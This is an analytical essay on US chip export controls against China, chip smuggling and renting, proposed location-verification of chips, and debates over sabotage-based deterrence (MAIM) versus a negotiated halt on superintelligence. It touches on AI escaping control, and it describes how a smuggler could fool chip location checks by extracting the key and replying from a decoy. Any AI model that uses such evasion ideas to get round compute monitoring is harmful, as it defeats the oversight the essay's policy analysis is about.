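The first broad controls, issued on 7 October 2022, covered Nvidia's A100 and other chips with both a TPP of at least 4,800 and very fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with versions for China, the A800 and H800, that had slower links but did arithmetic just as fast. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s.

A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the rules and dropped the link-speed test. BIS also put two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries on its Entity List, a blacklist of foreign buyers. Factories abroad would need a licence to make chips for them, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

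Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP just below the 2,400 threshold for the next set of restrictions. It does arithmetic at about 15% of the H100's speed but moves data in and out of memory faster, so it is poor for training and fairly good for inference.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Speed compared with an H100 | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 32% | Restricted since October 2022 |
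| H800 | 15,832 | 100% | Legal until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 15% | Stopped in April 2025; allowed again from July |
| H200 | 15,832 | 100% | Licences case by case since January 2026 |
| B200 | About 36,000 | 227% | Too fast for the January 2026 policy |

In January 2025, the departing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a licensing system for most of the world. Countries and companies that accepted security conditions would have got access to large clusters, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains. American allies and the chip industry protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced it wouldn't enforce the rule. The rule might have been the most useful export control for a government planning a halt, because it would have made BIS track large clusters in friendly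 countries as well as hostile ones.

The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. In December it agreed to sales of the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's TPP. The conditions appeared in the Federal Register in January 2026. For each chip model, a seller may ship China at most half as many chips as it ships to US customers, and it must not delay American orders to do so. Chinese buyers must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026) adds that the sales carry a 25% tariff and that an outside laboratory must test the chips.

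The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and mainly covers renting chips. Chinese companies had been using American chips in other countries' data centers, which was generally legal as long as they didn't own them. According to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026), a US agency began mapping these arrangements in August, after the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3. BIS (2026) described the new rule as a way to stop companies getting around the limits on shipping chips. Unusually, it said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule.

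Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data center that provides more than 12 million TPP in total to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. In H100s, that is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 760 chips

At 50% utilisation, 760 H100s would take a month to reach MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP and 42 years to repeat Grok 4's training. The 760-chip threshold is therefore far below what a frontier developer needs, though nearly 50 times the 16 chips MIRI would allow. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS adds together sites that are networked to work as one. A Chinese company might try to stay under the threshold by renting 700 chips at each of twenty sites, and whether BIS counted them together would depend largely on how it interpreted "linked".

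The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the Commerce Department considers likely places for buyers to divert them. American companies are exempt there if the exporter files monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Data centres that already serve Chinese customers on this scale have 90 days to get a licence. The same rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

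CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) links the timing of the department's move to Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's chief executive the week before. Huang, who has since returned, had admitted a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that bought Nvidia chips and rented them to Chinese firms.

### What the controls have achieved

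China has received few of the chips it may now buy. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since December 2025, less than a tenth of a percent of the world's stock of AI chips. The American quota would presumably have allowed many more. Beijing has also been discouraging purchases. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that Chinese regulators had told leading companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market.

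Chinese factories haven't filled the gap. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. On paper, Huawei's 910C was about 80% as fast as Nvidia's H100, but the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that a system built from 910Cs used more than twice as much electricity per calculation as Nvidia's best. Epoch AI put Huawei's share of the world's AI chips in 2025 at roughly 6%, which implies well over 200,000 chips. Part of the difference may come from old stock. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found that Huawei had used other companies as a front to get more than two million chip dies from TSMC, enough for a million 910Cs. If so, some of Huawei's apparent progress came from a failure of enforcement and will be hard to repeat.

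Smuggling and renting have made up for a large part of the shortage. Grunewald thinks they account for almost half of China's AI computing power. Megaspeed alone reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request, it couldn't find about 50,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* (Ferreira, 2026) covers another investigation into sales to China.

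*No Red Flags*, written by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) for SemiAnalysis, estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China draw more than 1.5 gigawatts. At 1.3 kilowatts for each H100 and its share of the cooling, that would be about 1.2 million H100s, or more computing power if many of the chips are newer. Some of the evidence comes from trade statistics. China records 75 times as much in server imports from Taiwan as Taiwan records in server exports to China, because China lists where a server was made and Taiwan lists its first destination. Servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, which is about right for AI servers and far too high for ordinary ones.

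The trade figures show that expensive servers reach China through other countries, but they also include servers that are legal to sell. The 1.5-gigawatt estimate rests partly on data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers, so outsiders can't easily check it. Still, the estimates are large enough that Nvidia's earlier claim that it had seen no evidence of smuggling is hard to believe.

Chinese companies have also found a way to get more from their chips through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This takes less computation than developing the same abilities from scratch. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials, in July talks, had defended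 distillation as a standard technique.

The officials have a point, since developers everywhere use distillation and the practice isn't illegal in itself. But OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models, so a customer that does is probably breaking a contract. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason China has narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the US official is right, limits on chips can slow China only as long as American companies also keep others from copying their models.

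The controls seem to have made computing power scarcer and more expensive in China without cutting it off. It is hard to say how much of America's nine-to-one advantage comes from the controls, because American companies invest far more in AI and would probably have more chips even if China could buy freely.

### How the controls could help a halt

A halt depends on knowing where the chips are, and export controls have produced licences, customs forms and sales records that inspectors could start from. Enforcing the controls has also given BIS some practice in finding shell companies. But the Megaspeed case shows how incomplete the records are. If 50,000 chips can go unaccounted for at one of Nvidia's bigger customers, even for a while, inspectors would need a more reliable way to locate chips than paperwork.

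Fewer chips in China also mean a longer breakout time if China leaves the agreement. Suppose a dangerous model needed 10^28 FLOP, roughly ten times Astra's total. At 50% utilisation, a million H100s would take nearly eight months to train it, and four million would take less than two. The smaller stock would therefore give other governments about six more months to respond.

Export controls would slow cheating on a shutdown by China, but not by the United States. With nine times China's computing power, the United States could finish the same secret training run in a ninth of the time. Chinese officials would therefore have good reason to ask Washington to switch off some of its own chips or let China have more.

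That request might be useful, because it means Washington can trade the controls for concessions. In 2025 the United States lifted limits on chip-design software after China agreed to resume exports of rare earths, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that H20 sales were part of the same bargain. These deals show that both governments will treat export controls as negotiable, but they concerned trade, so they don't show that Beijing would accept limits on its AI research in exchange for chips.

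The objection is that Washington keeps giving up its leverage. It allowed H200 sales in exchange for a tariff and some conditions on customers, but got no Chinese commitment on AI safety. Each sale made for money leaves less to offer in later negotiations, though the fastest chips and the best chipmaking machines are still restricted.

Chip controls may also lead to tools that inspectors could use. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that AI chips report their own location. Several computers in known places, called landmarks, each send the chip a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes four milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer. Several landmarks together can locate a chip to within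 tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to tell which country it is in.

A smuggler's best way to fake the chip's location would be to extract its secret key and answer from a decoy near the landmark, so the key has to be very difficult to remove. Hendrycks and colleagues would also have chips stop working if they cross a border, detect tampering or go too long without a fresh authorisation. They think manufacturers could add much of this to existing chips by updating the firmware, the software built into the hardware. They expect these measures to reduce smuggling but not end it.

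The Chip Security Act, one of the three bills Amodei supports, would require location checks on the chips that American companies export. During a halt, the checks would be most useful for confirming that registered chips hadn't left the country. They couldn't be used to distinguish a registered building from a secret one in the same city, and they would miss chips whose owners had never installed the checks.

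China is already suspicious of chips that can be tracked or disabled remotely. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had a "backdoor", citing American politicians' calls for tracking features. A government that fears Washington could switch off its data centers in a crisis won't want to fill them with such chips. Under a treaty, both countries might agree on a simpler check that reports a chip's location to a joint body and can't disable anything. Engineers from both sides would have to examine the design, and agreement would be easier before Congress makes an American version compulsory.

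### How they could get in the way

Beijing can reasonably see the controls as an attempt to hold China back. According to its text, the November rule will "undermine the ability" of companies based in countries of concern to train advanced models (quoted in Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). American companies face no federal limit on the same training. A Chinese official who hears Washington call superintelligence a danger to everyone might conclude that Washington considers it dangerous only when China builds it.

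Supporters of the controls can answer that countries often restrict sales to a rival before they reach an arms agreement, and that Beijing has more reason to negotiate when it has something to gain. This is plausible only if the restrictions would end in exchange for something China could do. A Chinese company can't change its nationality, but it could qualify under rules that depended on behaviour, such as whether a buyer accepts inspections.

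The controls also encourage China to build a supply chain that no foreign inspector can watch. If TSMC made China's chips, American, Dutch and Taiwanese companies would know roughly how many there were. Outsiders already have to estimate Huawei's output, and the highest estimates are several times the lowest. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which hadn't yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

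China would probably be doing much of this anyway. It started its national chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before the controls, and has discouraged companies from buying Nvidia chips even when they were available. MIRI considers China's progress slow because each step of the process is so complex. Clusters of inferior chips are also easier to find, since they need more chips and more electricity to do the same work. But the controls have removed Chinese companies' main reason to resist the policy, which was that they could get Nvidia's better chips. If the machine works by 2030, a halt negotiated after that will have to cover a second complete supply chain.

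Smuggling does more immediate harm, because high prices reward people who can move chips without records, and inspectors would later have to find those chips. If a Chinese company bought the same chips openly, there would at least be an invoice. But open sales would give China more chips overall, and nobody would inspect those either without a treaty. I doubt that smuggling alone is a good argument for dropping the controls, though it is a good one for enforcing them properly, which would require many more inspectors at BIS.

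Renting is different, and the November rule may work against a halt. When a Chinese company trains a model in Malaysia, somebody outside China can count the chips, monitor them and, if necessary, unplug them. If Chinese companies lose access to those chips, some will turn to smugglers or to Huawei. According to Nanos and colleagues, Nvidia has reportedly told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and some data centers with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips, which could easily end up somewhere harder to monitor.

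BIS could avoid this because the rule requires a licence and isn't a complete ban. It could grant licences to data centers that report how much computing power each Chinese customer uses and whether it is for training. That would give the US government better information than it has about clusters inside China, without a new treaty. But Chinese companies might not want to reveal so much to a rival government. They may have another option, since Nanos and colleagues note that a Chinese company can still legally build a data center in the United States and use it from abroad.

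### The same controls with different targets

The United States uses export controls to keep chips from China. Hendrycks and colleagues would use the controls against terrorists and small pariah states, while MIRI would use them against any country that did not join an agreement.

| | Current American policy | MAIM | MIRI's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who goes without chips | Chinese companies | Terrorists and rogue states | Countries outside the agreement |
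| China's part | Target | Tracks its own chips | Helps to enforce the controls |
| Limits on American training | None | None by treaty, but China may sabotage it | Same as China's |
| Main purpose | Keep the United States ahead | Keep AI from people whom threats won't deter | Prevent superintelligence everywhere |

MAIM needs controls of this kind because a terrorist group with no data centers of its own has little to lose from sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues would have sellers register every high-end chip, its owner and each later transfer. Officials would visit data centers, watch them through tamper-evident cameras and check that broken or obsolete chips were out of use. The paper recommends that superpowers compete in areas such as making chips and drones rather than try to be the only one with capable AI.

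They hope China would copy the system. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid to secure its nuclear and chemical weapons under the Nunn–Lugar programme, because neither country wanted them to reach terrorists. China has the same interest in keeping AI chips away from people who might use them to make a biological weapon. But the paper's example of smuggling is a company in Singapore that sends its chips illegally to China. Asking for China's help against smugglers would be difficult while most of the smuggling was to China.

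MIRI's version is the strictest, but it treats the United States and China alike. Scher and colleagues list export controls on chips and chipmaking inputs among the agreement's nonproliferation measures. China would join in enforcing the controls, so Huawei couldn't sell chips to a country that Washington and Beijing had agreed to exclude.

These differences matter because export controls and a shutdown would use many of the same tools. A chip register built to keep chips from China could later help keep them from North Korea or from a company that breaches a halt. Someone who wants a treaty can therefore support better tracking now while opposing a wider ban on sales to China, though the same bill often includes both. The Remote Access Security Act, which passed the House by 369 votes to 22, would give BIS firmer legal power over rented chips, and a future government could use that power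 to monitor everyone or only to shut China out.

### Rare earths

China has its own export controls, including on rare earths. These 17 metals go into strong magnets, lasers and polishing materials, which are used to produce chipmaking machines, hard disks and missiles. China refines around nine-tenths of the world's supply. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute, it began to require export licences for seven of the metals, and within weeks some foreign car factories had to stop work.

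In October 2025 Beijing announced a much broader system of export controls, which borrowed the American idea of regulating products abroad. Foreign companies would have needed Chinese permission to export goods containing even 0.1% of Chinese rare earths by value, and China would have considered sales for the most advanced chips case by case. Ten days earlier, BIS had extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. Trump and Xi met at the end of October, and each side agreed to suspend its new measure for a year.

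China's control over the supply of rare earths limits how hard Washington can push. If the United States cut off all chips and chipmaking machines to force China into a halt, China could withhold rare earths and hurt American factories within weeks, while a lack of new chips might take a year or more to hold back Chinese AI. Several other countries are trying to open their own mines and refineries, but this takes years. Threatening to withhold rare earths speeds up that effort, so Beijing has to be careful about doing it too often.

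It might be useful for both sides to have this kind of leverage. Each could punish the other for breaking an agreement without a military attack, and could easily reverse the punishment. But a dispute over something unrelated, such as tariffs or Taiwan, could lead to the same restrictions and end the AI agreement too. China's position would be an asset inside a coalition, because MIRI's plan includes restrictions on the raw materials that outsiders would need for AI chips, and China is best placed to impose them.

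### If Beijing joined a halt

If China agreed to MIRI's limits and admitted inspectors, Washington would have to relax some export controls, keep others and apply some to American companies for the first time.

The headquarters test would be the first rule to relax. If Chinese companies obeyed the same training limits as American ones, there would be little reason to stop them renting monitored chips abroad. Washington could then also sell more chips to registered Chinese sites. Chips like the H20 would suit these sites because they run existing models well but are slow to train new ones. The safeguard would be incomplete, because enough slow chips can still do a large training run, and some modern training consists largely of inference, which the H20 does well.

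Chip sales to China would narrow the gap gradually. If they raised China's computing power by a quarter, America's advantage would fall from nine-to-one to about seven-to-one. Washington could instead make the two countries' breakout times more equal by putting some American chips into sealed storage. American companies would strongly oppose this, but it would leave fewer chips for either side to misuse.

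The controls on chipmaking machines should probably stay in place longest. If the other side cheats, a government can stop selling chips, and the ones it has already sold will become obsolete, but it can't take back a lithography machine. Chinese leaders would rightly object that this keeps them dependent on foreigners. They might accept it if the agreement also capped chip production everywhere, because nobody would then need many new machines.

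A shutdown would require broader controls than Washington has now. Export law barely covers a chip shipped from Nvidia to a data center in Texas, so Congress would need to pass a law to register and monitor American clusters. The threshold would have to fall from 760 H100s to MIRI's figure of 16. Friendly countries that now buy freely would face the same limits if they stayed outside the agreement, and China would need matching controls on Huawei's chips and on any machines it learned to make.

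The president could do some of this quickly. BIS issued the November rule without asking for public comment and could loosen it the same way. Congress may make that harder. The AI Overwatch Act, another of the bills Amodei supports, would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China. Congress could use that power to stop a president from trading the controls for soybean purchases, but it could also block a deal that exchanged them for a halt.

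Timing would also be difficult, because China would want chips before it let inspectors in, and the United States would want inspectors in first. They could proceed in small steps, with one shipment for each group of sites that China opened. If Washington promised to lift the controls on machines only when the halt ended, it would give up nothing in the meantime. But China would then have a reason to want the halt over sooner, and the United States would have a reason to prolong it.

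## Would sabotage or strikes hold a rival back, or start a war?

Export controls slow a rival by withholding chips. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies on the harsher threat of sabotage. Researchers at RAND, MIRI and IAPS objected in 2025 that this threat wouldn't work or would be too dangerous to make. Hendrycks and Khoja, of the Center for AI Safety, replied that September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025).

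### Unclear red lines

A red line is a step that a state has said it will answer with force or sabotage. Nuclear deterrence has an obvious one, since a nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else, but AI improves gradually. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, call this a "salami slicing problem". If the United States moves towards superintelligence in small enough steps, China never gets a clear moment to respond.

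Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully automated AI research as the red line, and they argue that a red line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have suggested that they might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested them by taking down the power grid. Delaney's later paper for IAPS gives a similar example. NATO countries haven't specified what a Russian aircraft must do before they shoot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would shoot.

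A vague threat can deter, but a government still has to decide when to carry it out. Everyone can see when a power grid fails or a jet crosses a border, so the two governments argue only about what to do next. Companies automate research gradually and internally, so a Chinese analyst who watched Claude take on more of Anthropic's research would have found no obvious point at which to recommend sabotage. Full automation would be a clear threshold in theory, but a company that reaches it may already be close to superintelligence.

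MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique by David Abecassis, proposes drawing the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centers. Outsiders can observe both. Abecassis accepts that a line there would delay some of the benefits of AI. MAIM would then require much the same restraint as MIRI's treaty. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that earlier lines may be necessary and expect inspections to make them workable.

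### Mistakes about what a rival is doing

Jason Ross Arnold describes two ways to misread a rival in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). (Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers, which also published his reply.) The United States might see China stockpiling chips and sabotage what was really a national cloud computing service. Or it might count the chips correctly but miss a better algorithm, which satellites can't photograph. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, and its developers credited much of their success to better algorithms.

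Arnold thinks the fear of missing something would weigh more heavily, because a government that wrongly holds back might lose everything, while one that wrongly attacks might still contain the crisis. Each side knows the other reasons this way, so each has a motive to attack first. Mazarr warns in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", as he had earlier with his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller.

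Hendrycks and Khoja reply that racing to superintelligence creates these dangers with or without MAIM. Intelligence agencies already spy on foreign AI projects, and military hackers already prepare attacks on foreign computers. MAIM would add talks about red lines, an agreed order of escalation and inspections.

This reply half succeeds. A government that had never heard of MAIM could still panic about a rival's data center. But a government that adopted MAIM would build up its means of attack and announce that it was ready to use them, which would give the other side more reason to panic. The inspections meant to calm everyone don't exist yet, and Abecassis finds the plan for getting them circular, because a state is supposed to win inspections by threatening a dangerous project, but without inspections it may not know which project to threaten. It could threaten something else, but that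 is a form of blackmail, which states have good reason to resist.

Erica Lonergan, a political scientist at Columbia University, thinks governments would do better to deter particular military uses of AI than its development. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan 2025) argues that a state can hardly make a clear threat about a future system if it can't describe the system's features or reliably tell when a rival is close to building it. Deterring particular uses, however, would do nothing about a system that escaped control before anyone used it as a weapon.

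### What sabotage would achieve

Sabotage might only slow a project. Developers track a model closely during training and can go back to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Abecassis has taken part in exercises in which players acting for the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects. In his experience, the attacks slowed both sides but never stopped either.

Even a very large attack on the chips themselves might not set a country back for long. Suppose it destroyed nine-tenths of them, and new chips kept arriving at the recent worldwide rate, which multiplies the total by 2.6 each year. The country would have as many chips as before the attack after *t* years, where

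2.6^*t* − 0.9 = 1

*t* = log 1.9 ÷ log 2.6 ≈ 0.67 years, or 8 months

This is optimistic, because the victim would also need undamaged buildings and power supplies for the new chips. China would take longer because export controls limit what it can buy, so the threat is weakest against the country that is ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that powerful states could also block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years. But most of those chips come from Taiwan, and a state that cut off Taiwan's factories would damage industries everywhere, probably including its own.

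Their main answer is that MAIM can be useful without stopping a project. Sabotage signals alarm, forces the rival to spend money on protection and may push it towards less dangerous methods. If the rival hardens its sites and refuses to negotiate, other states at least learn what kind of rival they face. This is a fair defence of sabotage as a way to buy time, and an eight-month delay would be longer than most estimates of the American lead. But it is a weaker claim than the original one, that no state would dare to try.

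Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr doubt that the threat of attack would stop a determined state from pursuing its AI project. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they argue that a state loses about the same thing whether it halts the project itself or a rival attacks it, "loss of the program" in both cases, so a state that races and fails is hardly worse off than if it had never raced.

To see how much this matters, measure everything from the position of a state that has stopped. Success is worth *V*, sabotage leaves the state worse off by *K*, and the chance of sabotage is *q*. Racing is then worth (1 − *q*)*V* − *qK* on average, and the threat deters only if

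*q* > *V* ÷ (*V* + *K*)

If *K* were zero, even certain sabotage would give the state no reason to stop. The objection is stronger if the victim can rebuild. If a sabotaged project keeps a fraction *f* of its original value, the threshold rises to *V* ÷ ((1 − *f*)*V* + *K*), and no threat of sabotage deters the state unless *K* is greater than *fV*. The table shows the chance of sabotage needed to deter a state that values success at 10 (*V* = 10).

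| Extra cost of sabotage (*K*) | Sabotage ends the project | Project keeps half its value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | Nothing deters |
| 10 | 50% | 67% |
| 30 | 25% | 29% |

Delaney's estimates for IAPS show how far the real chance might fall short. He puts a 70% chance on China expecting near-total loss of power if the United States alone builds superintelligence, and a 60% chance on China then delaying the American project by at least six months. The combined chance of 42% deters only if *K* is about 14, so the harm from sabotage would have to exceed the gain from success. Delaney also gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down, which makes the chance of all three about 25%. These are one researcher's guesses, but MAIM needs all three to happen.

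Hendrycks and Khoja don't believe a state would race at all costs if it expected a strong response, which amounts to saying that *K* would be large. The critics have the better argument here. The wasted money alone won't make *K* large, because a government that hopes to dominate the world can write off a $40 billion data center. Abecassis concludes that MAIM would have to threaten things other than AI projects, which is where escalation becomes most dangerous.

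The threat of sabotage more easily deters a government that fears losing control of its own AI. Suppose the government values success at 10 and sees a 10% chance of a disaster five times as bad as success is good. Without sabotage, the attempt is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. If the loss from being sabotaged, *K*, is 10, a 29% chance of sabotage is enough to deter the government. So Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) works best on governments that are already afraid of superintelligence, which are also the ones most likely to sign a treaty.

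### Threatening a nuclear power

A government that threatens sabotage can face threats in return. Wildeford and Delaney note that American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders would have to consider the risk of such a response before sabotaging an American cluster, and might decide that American dominance was less dangerous. Washington could strengthen the warning by promising massive retaliation in advance.

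Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same American threat to show that vague red lines work, but this evidence counts against their answer to another objection. If the threat has protected the power grid, it might protect data centers too, especially since, according to Latitude Media, President Trump signed an order in July 2025 declaring them critical national security infrastructure.

Proponents of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) argue that, unlike nuclear deterrence, it doesn't depend on retaliation or on knowing who was responsible. A state may hold back because it expects sabotage, even if it could never prove who did it. This is convincing for limited, covert sabotage. China, Russia and the United States have broken into one another's networks for decades without going to war. In February 2024, American agencies announced that Chinese hackers had gained access to American infrastructure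 so they could disrupt it in a crisis. Washington publicised the intrusion and removed what malware it could. But the hackers hadn't yet broken anything, and nobody knows how Washington would respond if they wrecked a $40 billion site.

The case that attacks would hold a rival back is much less convincing for missile strikes than for sabotage. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, so a threat to destroy the whole industry isn't credible. A threat against one or two sites is more credible, but carrying it out would delay the rival for less time.

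In an essay in Perry World House's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that neither an intensive arms race nor a preemptive attack is justified, because even superintelligence probably couldn't make a country safe from nuclear retaliation. The attacker would need an enormous number of things to go right in an operation it could never rehearse, while its enemy looked for ways around any new defence. A country that could still destroy a few American cities would remain dangerous to invade or blackmail.

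If Fearon is right, China has more to fear from a war to prevent an American superintelligence than from the superintelligence itself. Hendrycks and Khoja still think superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence. Neither side can prove its case, because the technology doesn't exist. Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that act against everyone, so his argument doesn't address the fear of losing control.

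Russia presents a separate difficulty because it has no frontier AI project for others to threaten, so the arrangement isn't mutual in its case. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves suggest that a country in its position might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

### Too fast or too slow

Abecassis also worries that automated AI research could reach superintelligence before anyone could identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja take this to mean within days or weeks, and reply that in most projections it would take months to years. They may be right about the projections, but nobody has seen such a process.

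Even months could be too little time for a state to act. Its spies would have to notice the project and convince their leaders, who would then have to decide how to respond to a nuclear-armed rival on uncertain evidence. The world learned about Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and Israel and the United States bombed it 23 years later. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, observes in the Perry World House collection that Cold War deterrence became fairly stable only after long work on strategy and diplomacy. The strategic situation in AI could change within weeks or months. Mazarr adds that a state that finished its superintelligence in time could use it to block the attack, so a rival would have to act early, when its evidence was weakest.

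Very slow progress would weaken MAIM in a different way. Mazarr expects superintelligence to come from "a thousand incremental steps", with large gains in some fields and small ones in others. No country would then get a sudden, complete advantage, and sabotage would hardly be worth the risk. Delaney explains that the argument for MAIM applies when progress is slow enough for China to notice and fast enough to give the United States a decisive lead. The forecast of months to years falls roughly in that range, so if it is right, the reply to Abecassis succeeds.

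Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States hide, spread out and harden its AI infrastructure so that a first strike couldn't succeed. He admits that the two governments trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem. A promise might reassure a government that expected slow progress, but it would do little for one that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage within a year, because the rival could then break its word. Hiding and hardening clusters would also make a later halt much harder to verify.

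### Osirak, Stuxnet and Iran

Governments have attacked foreign nuclear programmes several times to delay them. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to the "ongoing US preemption" of Iran's programme. The table gives the results of three cases.

| Attack | Delay | Reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Israel on Iraq's Osirak reactor, 1981 | Disputed | The UN Security Council condemned it unanimously; Iraq didn't retaliate |
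| Stuxnet, a computer worm, on Iran's centrifuges, discovered in 2010 | Estimates from almost nothing to two years | Iran replaced the machines and built up its own hacking forces |
| Israel and the United States on Iran's nuclear sites, June 2025 | Official American estimates from a few months to two years | Iran fired missiles at Israel and an American base in Qatar, and suspended cooperation with inspectors |

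Osirak is the most ambiguous case. Israel destroyed the reactor before it had started up, and Iraq never rebuilt it. But the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that Iraq had no firm weapons programme beforehand and that the attack led it to start a secret one. By the Gulf War of 1991, that programme was close to being able to make a bomb. Iraq's weak response to the attack is also poor evidence of how other countries would respond, because Iraq was already at war with Iran.

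Stuxnet, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed around a thousand centrifuges, which Abecassis puts at about 11% of those it could have reached. It is the best precedent for covert sabotage because it did physical damage without starting a war. It also shows the limits of sabotage, since the target was a single, highly specialised plant and Iran kept enriching uranium.

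The 2025 strikes did more damage but had greater drawbacks. Inspectors could no longer account for Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium, so the attackers knew less about the programme than before. A government that bombed an AI project might also lose track of it. The researchers would keep their knowledge, and the owner would have a strong reason to hide the next cluster. Whatever delay the strikes caused, they didn't settle the conflict, and by March 2026 the United States and Israel were at war with Iran again.

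A delay of one or two years would be worth more in AI than it was in Iran because the American lead is so short. But none of these attacks was aimed at a nuclear-armed great power, and each victim was much weaker than its attacker. In a closer case, American officials considered destroying China's nuclear facilities in 1963 and 1964, before it could test a bomb, and asked whether the Soviet Union might help. The Soviets weren't interested, the United States decided against attacking alone, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. China couldn't have struck back at the United States with nuclear weapons at that time, but it could now.

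### Attacks on data centers in the Gulf

In early March 2026, during the American and Israeli war with Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026) describes the attacks as a deliberate attempt to cast doubt on the Emirates' plans for AI, and argues that the attempt failed.

Latitude Media lists plans for a five-gigawatt site called Stargate UAE (nearly five times the power of New Carlisle), $15.2 billion of Microsoft investment in the Emirates, and a 500-megawatt xAI data center in Saudi Arabia. All of this was still under construction a month after the attacks. AGSI, an institute that studies the Gulf states, expected some big projects to stall but no general retreat, because the money and political support were still there. It urged Gulf governments to protect data centers,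 undersea cable stations and the power systems that serve them as a single class of critical infrastructure.

The attacks show that a government at war will treat a data center as a target and that cheap drones can reach one. They are weaker evidence about MAIM, because Iran hit working cloud sites and wasn't trying to stop a particular training run. American companies released much stronger models later that year. The attacks also don't show whether bombing a data center would start a war, because one was already under way.

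The risk of attack is an argument against putting frontier clusters abroad. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centers may increasingly attract adversaries who want to harm their rivals. A site in the Gulf is within range of Iranian drones that couldn't reach Texas. It may also look like a safer target to a great power, because an attack on an American company's building in Abu Dhabi is an attack on the Emirates, and Washington might not respond as it would to an attack on Abilene. A rival might therefore attack overseas sites first, expecting less risk of escalation, and could be badly wrong.

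The host country gains influence too. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* describes a growing mutual dependence, in which Washington relies on the Gulf to expand AI quickly and the Gulf states rely on American technology. If the United States later agreed to a halt, it would need the Gulf states' help to shut down or inspect clusters on their soil, and they might ask for something in return.

### What the law allows

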